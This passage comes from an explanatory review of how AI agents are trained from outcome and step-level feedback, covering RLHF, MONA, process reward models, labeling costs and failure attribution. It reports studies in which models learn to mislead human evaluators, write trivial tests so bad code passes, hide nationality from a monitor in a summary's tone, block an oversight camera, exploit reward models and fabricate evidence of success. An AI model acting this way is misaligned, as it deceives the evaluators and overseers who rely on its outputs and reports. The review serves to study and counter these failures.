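Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using language models that answered questions about long passages or wrote short programs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model to get high scores from a second model that predicts human judgments. Wen and colleagues used two such predictors for the reading questions, one trained on judgments of similar answers and one on general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a predictor. But they had noticed that people checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

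They then asked people to judge answers from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. Participants earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
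|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, predictor trained on similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general predictor | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the rise wasn't due to less effort. The models' answers had become harder to check. On the reading questions, the trained model invented statistics and defended wrong answers more consistently. Its incorrect programs were more tangled, so evaluators gave up on following the logic and relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed in full. In one example, only the trained model's program fooled the evaluator, although it passed just 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier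 model's program.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The study used small models, now several generations old, that gave single answers instead of carrying out long tasks. Its evaluators also had limited time, and with an hour per program they would have caught more errors.

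The RLHS experiments later found a similar gap between customers' satisfaction and their true benefit. Replacing people with AI evaluators doesn't obviously help. Mohammadi cites work by Advani (2026) in which language-model judges had trouble detecting agents' false claims to have completed a task.

### Early steps that set up a better verdict

An agent that acts over several steps can also change how the evaluator will judge its work later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking in *MONA*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want, and the multi-step kind needs at least two steps that work only in combination. For example, writing an easy test earns little by itself, but it makes a bad program look good ten steps later.

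Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. In situation *sᵢ*, the agent learns to choose the action *a* that maximizes

$$r(s_i,a) + E\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big].$$

If the easy test leads to a high score later, the sum passes some of that score back to the test. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the sum and puts an overseer's judgment in its place:

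$$r^{I}(s_i,a) + r^{A}(s_i,a).$$

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for the action, and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps that the overseer expects to be useful. Later rewards don't reinforce earlier actions, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a trick for later.

TAMER has nearly the same structure, since it also ignores future rewards and relies on the trainer's foresight. Knox and Stone wanted to stop agents from going in circles to collect praise, whereas Farquhar and colleagues want to stop agents from learning plans that people can't follow well enough to judge.

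They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so that a trivial program would pass. It scored well on its own tests and poorly on a hidden set of better ones. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the hidden set. (Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that it had room to improve.)

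The second environment was a loan office. A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally, but described the same finances with suspicion when the applicant was English. Its decisions were more accurate than the finances alone allowed, and the monitor did not detect the encoding. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance collapsed. The MONA model did about as well as the finances alone allowed, and the swap did not affect its performance.

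In the third, a simple agent on a grid earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the session after one box. Agents that planned far enough ahead used a box to block the camera and then scored twice. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent had to look several steps ahead to do the task well, but for some numbers of steps it still succeeded without learning to block the camera.

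MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. In another version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the summary, and the approval depended on whether that decision was correct. The trained model went back to hiding nationality in its tone, because this also helped the copy decide correctly. MONA therefore conflicts with RLHS, which improves judgments by showing evaluators the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight can help against one-step deception, such as telling a customer what they want to hear, but argue that it brings back the incentive for multi-step tricks. In RLHS the chatbot couldn't influence the simulated outcome, which removes much of the danger, but an agent that writes its own tests can influence the outcome used to judge it.

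To get this safety, an overseer would have to assess all 40 of the coding agent's steps, and the final verdict would train only the last one. If the overseer also thought that the wrong file looked promising, the failed repair would not correct step 3. MONA therefore gives up the information that most credit assignment methods try to recover. It also doesn't prevent one-step tricks, such as writing a program that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer.

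The agent also can't learn good moves that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose misbehavior they considered limited and still detectable. They proposed it for future systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate, and for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable.

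### The case for judging only the result

Move 37 is also an argument for judging only the result. Reviewers who score every step tend to favor familiar methods, so scoring only the result leaves the agent free to find better ones. This works well in Go because nobody can dispute who won.

*Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of research on agents, names low cost and high reliability as the main advantages of outcome rewards, since a program can often check a final answer without evaluating the steps that led to it. *My FAULT* (2026) warns that agents learn to exploit step rewards that come from a trained model, and it keeps the final result as the trusted signal.

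The best evidence for this view comes from Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to do everyday tasks in simulated apps and hidden tests check the result. The model earned a reward only if every test passed. It completed 86.9% of the standard tasks and 67.6% of the harder ones, and topped the public leaderboard in February 2026. The same approach raised another small model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, by 16.6 percentage points.

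Pu and colleagues argue that outcome rewards often seem too weak because researchers make too few attempts at each task. GRPO learns from a task only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of a mixed result in *n* attempts is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

If an agent completes a task 5% of the time, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. More attempts can therefore partly replace step rewards, without the risk of rewarding steps that look like progress but lead the wrong way. But the scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show whether the agent broke any rules along the way.

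Outcome rewards can teach a model to examine steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to judge solutions and rewarded them only for the final verdict, but they also got better at locating the first error. On agent trajectories, accuracy rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, a smaller and less consistent gain than in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that an agent can fail because it left something out or searched in the wrong place, so there may be no single faulty step to find.

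This defense is strongest where a program can check the result and the agent can't influence the check. It is much weaker when a person has to judge the result. At 15 minutes per verdict, 32 attempts at one hard repair would take eight hours to judge, and about one time in five, all 32 would fail and the agent would learn nothing from them.

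## Judging the steps instead of the result

With process-level feedback, an evaluator judges each step separately and can mark the coding agent's choice of file at step 3 as a mistake without penalizing the 37 competent steps after it. People rarely have time to judge every step of every training run, so developers usually collect a limited set of step labels and use them to train a process reward model, which scores new steps in place of a human judge.

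### What a label can mean

Step labels that look alike can measure different things. A label may record whether the step contains a mistake, how likely the run is to succeed after the step, or how much the step changed that likelihood. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) calls the likelihood of success a step's promise and the change its progress. In the earlier notation, promise is *Q(s,a)* and progress is the advantage, *A(s,a)*.

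Suppose that the coding agent notices its error at step 21, rereads the fault report and opens the right file, which raises its chance of acceptance from 5% to 60%. The labels then differ:

| Step | Free of mistakes? | Chance of acceptance afterwards | Change in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: opens the wrong file | No | 5% | −70 points |
| 20: makes a competent edit to that file | Yes | 5% | 0 |
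| 21: returns to the report and opens the right file | Yes | 60% | +55 points |

A model that learns progress scores steps 3 and 20 differently and rewards the recovery, whereas one that learns promise gives both steps the same score, even though only step 3 did any harm.

Xi and colleagues argue that judging steps by their correctness works better in mathematics than in agent tasks. A web agent that clicks the wrong button can go back, and an agent posting a comment may first have to leave the page to log in.

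Promise and progress have their own weakness, because both depend on whoever judges the final result. In the earlier example, deleting a failing test raised the chance of acceptance from 50% to 80%, so a progress label would count the deletion as an excellent step. A person asked whether the step itself was right would probably object. Only labels that judge the step directly can correct for a reviewer's bad judgment of the finished work.

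### Collecting labels and using the scores

Someone first has to divide the run into steps. Uesato and colleagues treat each line of a written solution as a step. For an agent, the natural step is one message or tool call.

Their annotators saw a mathematics problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. A mistake was major if the step was wrong, or if nobody could reach the right solution without undoing it. Every step before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and everything after it as incorrect, so one mark labeled the whole solution. Each label depends on whether all the steps so far are correct, so the same rule would give the coding agent's 37 competent steps the same label as step 3.

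Programs can also label steps. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method, which runs the agent forward several times from each step and uses the share of successful continuations as the label. Xi and colleagues describe a cruder version that counts a step as good if any continuation succeeds. If the agent chose the wrong file and each of 16 continuations still had a 5% chance of success, this rule would label the choice as good 56% of the time.

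*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that such labels infer the quality of a step from the final result. Its method uses a logic checker to write reasoning with a deliberate error at a chosen step, so the position of the first error is known for certain. This works only where a program can check every step, which rules out most agent work.

A trained process reward model can pick the best of several finished attempts, provide rewards for training, or guide a beam search, in which the agent tries several next actions, keeps the highest-scoring ones and continues from each. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, warns that beam search is impractical when an agent can't know in advance what its actions will do. For example, an agent shopping in a real store can't place five orders and keep the best one, but it can still propose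 several actions, score them and carry out only the highest-scoring one.

### Two comparisons in mathematics

The two studies that shaped this field reached different conclusions about whether step labels are worth the effort.

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on grade-school word problems. They trained one version on its own solutions that had reached the right answer and another on worked solutions written by people, which they count as process feedback because the solutions cover every step. Each version then wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a scoring model chose among them. One scoring model was trained on whether solutions ended in the right answer, and another on annotators' marks on the steps.

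| What the model learned from | How it chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers | Outcome-trained scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |

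Process feedback barely changed how often the final answer was right, but it greatly reduced the share of right answers with faulty reasoning. Most of that reduction came from imitating people. Replacing the outcome-trained scorer with the step-trained one lowered that share only from 4.4% to 3.5%, a small difference compared with the disagreement between annotators. The rates are 0.6% and 0.5% if an error counts only when both annotators saw it, and 8.3% and 6.5% if one annotator is enough.

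The outcome-trained scorer's predictions also agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to their dataset. In simple arithmetic, a wrong step probably rarely leads to the right number, so the final answer is a good guide to whether the steps are correct.

Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for step labels. They kept the method of generating solutions the same and varied only the scorer's training data, using either automatic checks of the final answer or human checks of every step. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), step labels improved performance by about 8%, roughly the gain expected from eight times as much training compute.

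The difference in design explains part of the disagreement. Uesato and colleagues mostly compared ways of training the model that solves the problems, whereas Lightman and colleagues compared ways of training the scorer. Uesato and colleagues also had only 9,856 step labels, from 1,560 solutions, while Lightman and colleagues' dataset, PRM800K, has roughly 800,000. With so few labels, Uesato and colleagues started their step-trained scorer from the outcome-trained one. A small number of step labels may add little to a scorer that has already learned from plentiful outcomes.

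### What verdicts can teach in theory

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie ask whether step feedback contains information that verdicts on whole runs cannot supply. They consider a fixed collection of *n* runs, each *H* steps long, made by an old policy. Every step has a true reward, but the learner sees only the total for each run. It looks for a reward function *r̂* whose totals come as close as possible to the real ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds for every new policy π:

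$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

*J*(π) is the new policy's true average total, and the other *J* is the total that the learned rewards predict for it. |𝓡| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, one of which must be the true one. *C*(π) measures how well the old runs cover the new policy's behavior. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often the new policy takes that action there to how often the old one did. ≲ leaves out a constant.

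A training method that needs step rewards can therefore use the estimated ones. The extra error this introduces shrinks as the number of runs grows and increases only polynomially with the task length *H*, so Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that learning from outcome feedback is statistically no harder than learning from process feedback, up to polynomial factors in *H*. They extend the result to comparisons between whole runs.

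Surprisingly, *C* concerns single actions. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random at each of 40 steps, and the new one always takes the better action. If earlier choices don't affect which situations come up, *C* is only 2, because the old policy took each action half the time. Earlier analyses suggested that learning from totals would depend instead on the new policy's exact sequence of 40 actions, which is about a trillion times more common under the new policy than it was in the old runs.

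That condition rarely holds for language-model agents. Choudhury and Xi et al. both define an agent's situation as the whole record so far. Two runs that differ at step 1 therefore never share a later situation, and *C* becomes as large as the ratio for whole runs. The theorem is still true, but its guarantee is useless unless the learner can treat similar records as the same situation.

Even with good coverage, the number of runs needed to keep the error constant can grow in proportion to *H*³, so going from 10 steps to 40 can take 64 times as many verdicts. The formula gives an upper limit, and the real requirement may be much lower.

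The theorem also doesn't help with exploration. If the old policy never opened the right file, *C* is infinite. The theorem assumes the totals are correct, so if reviewers accept repairs with deleted tests, the learner will estimate rewards that favor deleting tests.

Its definition of process feedback is also narrower than the everyday one. In the coding example, the only reward arrives with the verdict, so the true reward for each of the first 39 steps, including step 3, is zero. Revealing those zeros would give the learner no new information. A person who marks step 3 as a mistake is judging its consequences, and the theorem does not show that such judgments are redundant.

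Jia, Rakhlin and Xie give a separate reason to prefer progress labels to promise labels. They prove that the advantage of any policy is an ideal step reward, whereas rewarding steps with *Q* can lead to worse policies. For example, an agent that received its chance of success as a reward at every step would get more total reward by spending 20 steps at a 75% chance than by finishing in two. The advantage rewards only changes in that chance, so the agent would gain nothing by waiting.

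### Process reward models for agents

Xi and colleagues train a process reward model to predict both promise and progress. If *M*ₜ is the model's score after step *t* and *Q̂*ₜ is the current estimate of the chance of success, the model minimizes

$$\tfrac12\big(M_t-\hat Q_t\big)^2+\beta\big[(M_t-M_{t-1})-(\hat Q_t-\hat Q_{t-1})\big]^2,$$

with β = 1 in the experiments. The second term compares changes in the score, much as RUDDER does. A change in the score equals the advantage only if actions have predictable effects and no reward comes before the end.

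Each step's estimate is in effect a weighted average of the final result and the model's own scores for that step and later ones, so it doesn't require extra continuations from that step. Without discounting, the final result makes up about 60% of the estimate ten steps before the end, and less for earlier steps. Labeling each step from 16 continuations instead used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop, the simulated store, and led to a lower success rate in the widest search (70.5% against 76.0%).

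Xi and colleagues tested the scores in a beam search that kept eight partial runs and tried eight next actions from each. Besides WebShop, they used BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions on a grid, and TextCraft, where it makes items from Minecraft recipes. These are the results with a 3-billion-parameter model:

| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of expert runs, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
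| Search with an outcome-trained scorer | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with promise and progress | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Progress helped a great deal in the store and in crafting, but hardly at all on the grid. Each test had at most 100 tasks, with up to 20 rounds of interaction per task (six in the store). The simulations let the search return to an earlier point, which many real tasks don't allow.

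A different method by Choudhury, also called AgentPRM, runs the agent many times on the same tasks and labels each action with the average result of all runs that took that action after the same history. It trains a scorer on these labels, trains the policy to choose high-scoring actions while staying close to its previous version, and then repeats both steps with new runs. Training maximizes the score of each step separately, so it doesn't reward the policy for lingering where scores are high.

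On the household tasks in ALFWorld, three rounds raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. Choosing the best of 16 proposed actions at each step raised the final figure to 91.0%.

No person judged a step in either study. Both methods work backwards from automatic verdicts. Each of Choudhury's rounds used 10,000 runs, which would take a reviewer 2,500 hours at 15 minutes per run.

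### Rubrics for runs that fail

Methods that learn from verdicts need some runs to succeed. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that often none do early in training. When they sampled runs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of the groups that GRPO would compare contained no success. But human annotators and a language model examined the failed runs and found that 72.2% of the actions still provided useful information, such as a valid operation or measurable progress.

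To use that information, a language model writes a checklist, or rubric, for each type of task before training. Some items concern evidence, such as finding a relevant object, and others concern execution, such as completing a required operation. A third group lists invalid actions, which lose points. During training, TRCA checks each item against the observable effects of an action, without calling a judge model.

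A checklist can create the same loops as generous praise, because an agent could satisfy one easy item over and over. TRCA therefore combines two rewards:

$$r_t = 0.2\,r^{F}_t + 0.8\,r^{B}_t.$$

The foundational reward *r*ᶠ counts every item the step satisfies and subtracts points for invalid actions. The breakthrough reward *r*ᴮ counts only helpful items that no earlier step in the run has satisfied. If an item is worth 0.25, the agent earns 0.25 the first time and 0.05 each time after that. Using only the breakthrough reward removes the incentive to satisfy the same item again, but it also removes the penalty for invalid actions. It lowered ALFWorld success from 92.0% to 88.3%.

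TRCA adds the rubric rewards to the final result, compares steps taken in similar situations and combines this comparison with the GRPO score. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it beat GRPO by 92.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld and by 78.4% to 71.4% on WebShop. GraphGPO, an earlier method that connects agent runs into a graph, reached 91.7% and 75.5%, so TRCA's 0.3-point lead on ALFWorld is well within the variation between training runs. TRCA's gain in learning speed over GRPO is more impressive. On household tasks involving two objects, it reached 69.2% success after 3,840 agent runs, while GRPO had reached 46.7% after 6,400.

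For the coding agent, a rubric could reward reading the fault report and running the tests even if every repair failed. But TRCA uses one rubric for all tasks of a type, so the rubric can't specify which file this repair requires. The agent might earn points for finding new evidence when it opens the wrong file.

### What human step labels cost

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides human labels for long tasks on a computer desktop. It divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals that the agent must complete in order. For every step of a recorded run, annotators identified the subgoal it was aimed at and decided whether that subgoal was feasible. If it was, they also recorded whether the step made progress on it and whether the step completed it.

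This detail provides information that a final verdict leaves out. Under a final verdict, an agent that fails at the ninth subgoal gets the same score of zero as one that fails at the first, and an agent that completes everything may have wasted much of its time. Claude Opus 5 once completed every subgoal in a task but spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions.

The 67,264 labels took more than 5,000 person-hours, or about four and a half minutes per label including review. At one label per step, the coding agent's run would take about three hours to label, 12 times as long as the final verdict takes.

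One way to reduce the cost of labeling is to label only the runs where labels should help most. Uesato and colleagues, for example, used only problems that the model usually got wrong. Another is to let a language model do the labeling. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol label the whole set for about $250. The table compares GPT-5.6-Sol with a second human, using a score that gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight even if one is rare.

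| Question about the step | Second human | GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was it aimed at? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Was the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Did the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Did it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The model is nearly as good as a person at recognizing a completed subgoal but much worse at recognizing progress, the label that matters most for credit assignment. Wang and colleagues suspect that progress is partly a matter of opinion. If a step adds a new function to a program but also introduces a bug, a judge could reasonably say that it made progress or that it didn't. Wang and colleagues built the labels for evaluation and leave using them as training rewards to future work.

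### Whether judges agree about steps

If two careful people would label the same step differently, a process reward model partly learns who did the labeling. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, measured this kind of disagreement on 106 web tasks, each judged by at least two annotators. Annotators judged whether a reasonable user would consider the task done (outcome) and how well the agent had carried it out, ignoring obstacles outside its control (process). An agent that reached the right product but met a login wall could get full marks for process and fail on outcome.

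Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Annotators' κ was 0.57 for outcomes and 0.45 for process. When they instead scored process from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.8 or more as a pass, κ was 0.36. Part of that low figure comes from the cutoff, since the two annotators' scores differed by only 0.21 on average. Reading an AI verifier's reasoning only reduced the number of tasks on which annotators disagreed about process from 29 to 28.

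A methodical process can also mislead a judge. In one task, an agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the right filters, and an annotator was inclined to trust it, but the results included a cheaper car than the one it chose.

The annotators in *OSWorld-Pro* agreed far more, with κ between 0.85 and 0.99. They answered narrow questions about one subgoal at a time, had extensive training and labeled different tasks, so we can't tell from the studies which of these raised agreement. But narrow questions are the easiest of the three for a developer to copy. Rosset and colleagues add that the items in a rubric should be independent, because otherwise an agent loses points under several items for one early mistake. In the coding example, if the items were dependent, the agent would lose points for the choice at step 3 and again for every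 later step that relied on it.

But a judge can be shown too little of a run. In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) tested an AI judge that evaluated each screenshot of a phone agent's run separately. It was more lenient than a judge that saw the whole run and no better at separating good runs from bad ones. Mohammadi's step-checking judge, which caught hidden faults well, saw every step.

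### Step scores that training can exploit

A process reward model can be accurate on the runs it learned from but become inaccurate once an agent is trained to maximize its scores. In one of Choudhury's experiments, the reward model learned from 10,000 runs. After 400 steps of training, the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while its scores from the reward model kept rising. Training several reward models on different parts of the data did not reveal the problem, because all their scores rose together.

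*VeriGate* (2026) describes the general problem as policies exploiting systematic flaws in the scorer. A search can also exploit these flaws, without any training. With Xi and colleagues' smallest model, the success rate in the store using the outcome-trained scorer fell from 19.5% to 8.0% as the search widened, probably because a wider search finds more runs that the scorer wrongly rates highly. Using the scorer that combined promise and progress, the success rate rose from 30.5% to 62.5% over the same range.

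Better scorers should be harder to exploit, but researchers usually measure a scorer's quality by training an agent with it, so the result also depends on everything else in the training. *QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues, 2026) tests the scores directly by checking whether a method ranks actions in the same order as the *Q*-values of a strong reference policy. It compares 21 methods in four environments with six language models, in more than 1,200 experiments. Simply prompting a model to rate the action did consistently better than recent, more elaborate methods.

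This test is a useful filter that takes few resources, but an action that is promising for a strong agent may be a poor choice for a weaker one that can't follow it up. Because the test involves no training, it also can't show how reliable a score remains once an agent has learned to maximize it.

Training a model on a judge's scores of its written reasoning can also make that reasoning less revealing, because the model may learn to write what the judge approves of without changing what it does.

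Choudhury's main remedy is to retrain the scorer on runs from the latest policy and to keep each new policy close to the last. This restored progress for several rounds. But Choudhury knows of no reliable way to detect the problem without measuring the success rate, so a developer who trains the coding agent on step scores would still need people to judge some of its finished repairs.

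## Finding the step that caused a failure

A reviewer who rejects the coding agent's work could say which step ruined it instead of labeling all 40 steps. Researchers call this task failure attribution. A person or a model receives the full record of a failed run and names the decisive step.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* defines the decisive step as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Testing a candidate step would mean replacing that one action with a correct one and continuing the run from there. Annotators usually can't do this, so they read the log and imagine the result.

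### Three points in one failure

Suppose the coding agent may take at most 40 steps, and a proper repair takes 30. At step 3, the agent makes the mistake of opening the wrong file. It can still succeed if it starts over by step 11, but after that too few steps remain. The first test fails at step 13, so even an attentive reviewer who reacts to that test does so ten steps after the mistake and two steps after the last chance to recover.

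For *Failure as a Process*, annotators marked these three points in 1,184 failed runs of command-line tasks, which typically lasted 27 steps. The median run went wrong at step 7, was beyond recovery by about step 12, and showed the first visible sign at about step 16. "Beyond recovery" means only that the agent never did recover. The median gap between the first two points was a single step, so agents usually had less time to recover than the separate medians suggest.

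In one of the runs, an agent tried at step 2 to move into a project's directory. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had settled on building a website in the wrong directory. The first error message came at step 23, when it tried to save its work to a repository that wasn't there.

A reviewer could try to spot trouble before any such message. To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of a run and judge whether the run was already lost. When it raised an alarm, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the lost runs, or 28.8% when it also had the task's requirements. It rarely gave a warning while the agent could still recover. The end of a run can also mislead a reviewer, because in 26% of the failures the agent fabricated evidence of success, mostly after the run was beyond recovery.

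### How people locate the mistake

The Who&When dataset, which accompanies *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, averaging 22.2 steps each. Three experts divided the runs among themselves. For each run, they named the responsible agent and the decisive step, explained their choice, and noted any doubts. They discussed the doubtful cases until all three agreed, then checked one another's work.

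The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per run. At the same pace per step, finding the decisive step in the coding agent's run would take about 50 minutes. That is more than three times as long as the reviewer's verdict took, but far less than the three hours needed to label every step. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to decide which mistake was the most serious.

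The step that caused a failure is harder to find in longer runs. For *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 graduate students in computer science annotated failed runs that averaged 156.3 steps. They looked for the decisive step, defined as the earliest one that introduced a relevant error that was never repaired. If one agent followed another's faulty instruction, the instruction was the decisive step. When two students labeled the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Two experts settled the disagreements, and the final dataset has 1,140 runs.

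Other projects report much better agreement. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two people mark the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs, some of which are now released as the Traverse benchmark. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) collected three labels for each of 486 failures in customer service and programming.

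| Runs | Usual length in steps | Agreement on the step |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | 29 | κ = 0.91 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 10 to 33, depending on the field | κ = 0.73 |
| Qi and colleagues, programming | 120 | κ = 0.67 |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 | 40.3% identical |

Agreement between annotators seems to fall as runs get longer, although the tasks and rules also differ. Measured agreement can also be too high. In *Failure as a Process*, κ was between 0.78 and 0.94 for the main labels, but both annotators started from the same language-model draft, which may have made their answers more similar.

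### Asking a language model

The simplest automatic method is to show a language model the log and ask which agent and step caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* compared three ways to do this, mainly with GPT-4o. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, and reading step by step usually worked best for naming the step. On the shorter runs, a model that read the whole log at once found the right step less often than random guessing would.

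Newer models do better, but they still miss most decisive steps. Rahman and colleagues tested six, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the best scores were 26.8% on software repairs and 32.3% on computer tasks. In a 200-run sample from LongRCA Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 17.0% when it read the whole log.

Zhang and colleagues raised that to 30.0% with a method called RCTA, which needs no training. It summarizes the log in segments, collects the original text of suspicious steps, and adds the instructions that preceded them. The model then classifies an error as new or already present in the instructions. With a cheaper model on all 1,140 runs, RCTA found 24.1% of the decisive steps, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier method.

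Accuracy doesn't always fall steadily as runs get longer. In Who&When, it fell to almost zero for runs of 93 to 130 steps, but the whole comparison included only 58 runs. In LongRCA Bench, all six methods did best on the shortest runs, but accuracy went up and down among the longer ones. RCTA's accuracy rose from 18.6% in the second-longest group to 23.6% in the longest. Accuracy also didn't fall consistently as the distance from the cause to the end of the run increased. The median distance was 48 steps. In two of the five collections, every method did worse on the logs with the most text than on those with the least. The amount of text to search may matter more than how far the mistake is from the end of the run, but the groups also contained different kinds of tasks.

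### Training a model to find mistakes

A developer can also train a model to find the decisive step, using failed runs in which that step is already labeled. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produced more than 2,000 such examples without human annotators. For failed runs, a language model that had the correct answer proposed a better action at each step in turn, starting from the first. A program replayed the rest of the run after each replacement and labeled the first step whose replacement led to success as the decisive one. For successful runs, the program inserted a fault and kept the run as an example if it then failed.

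Replaying is closer to the definition than reading a log, but a single replay can mislabel a step because the agent may succeed just by trying again. Before step 3, the coding agent had a 75% chance of success. If the program replaced its first step, which didn't cause the failure, with an equally good one and let the agent continue, the new run would probably succeed, and the search would stop and wrongly identify step 1 as the cause.

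Even so, the trained 8-billion-parameter model found 20.7% of the decisive steps in Who&When's longer, hand-crafted systems, up from 3.5% before training. Rahman and colleagues trained an even smaller model, Scout, on human labels instead. It located first mistakes better than the much larger models they had tested, including in a scientific field it hadn't trained on.

Qi and colleagues focus on what happens after each mistake. In a sample of 50 failed runs, they counted an average of 7.62 errors per run. Of the errors that weren't decisive, the agent later repaired 62%, and another 7% stayed in place without affecting anything. A method that picks the first error would therefore often pick one that didn't matter.

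TrajDebug has to quote both the mistaken statement and the instruction or observation it contradicts. It then checks whether the agent corrected the mistake and whether the mistake left a trace in the final result. An error the agent repaired only after spending more than half of the run on it also remains a candidate. A language model makes the final choice among the candidates. Across seven sets of runs, TrajDebug averaged 34.1%, compared with 31.3% for the best model that simply read the log. The gap was wider on long programming runs, where TrajDebug scored 24.4% and the log-reading model scored 17.4%.

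### Learning without labeled mistakes

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OAT, a method trained only on successful runs because step labels are expensive. OAT turns each step into a list of numbers taken from inside a language model and learns how those numbers normally change over a successful run. In a failed run, it flags the steps furthest from the expected path as the likely causes. It needed only 100 successful runs and was at least 200 times faster than asking a language model. Its obvious weakness is that it can flag steps that are unusual but not bad.

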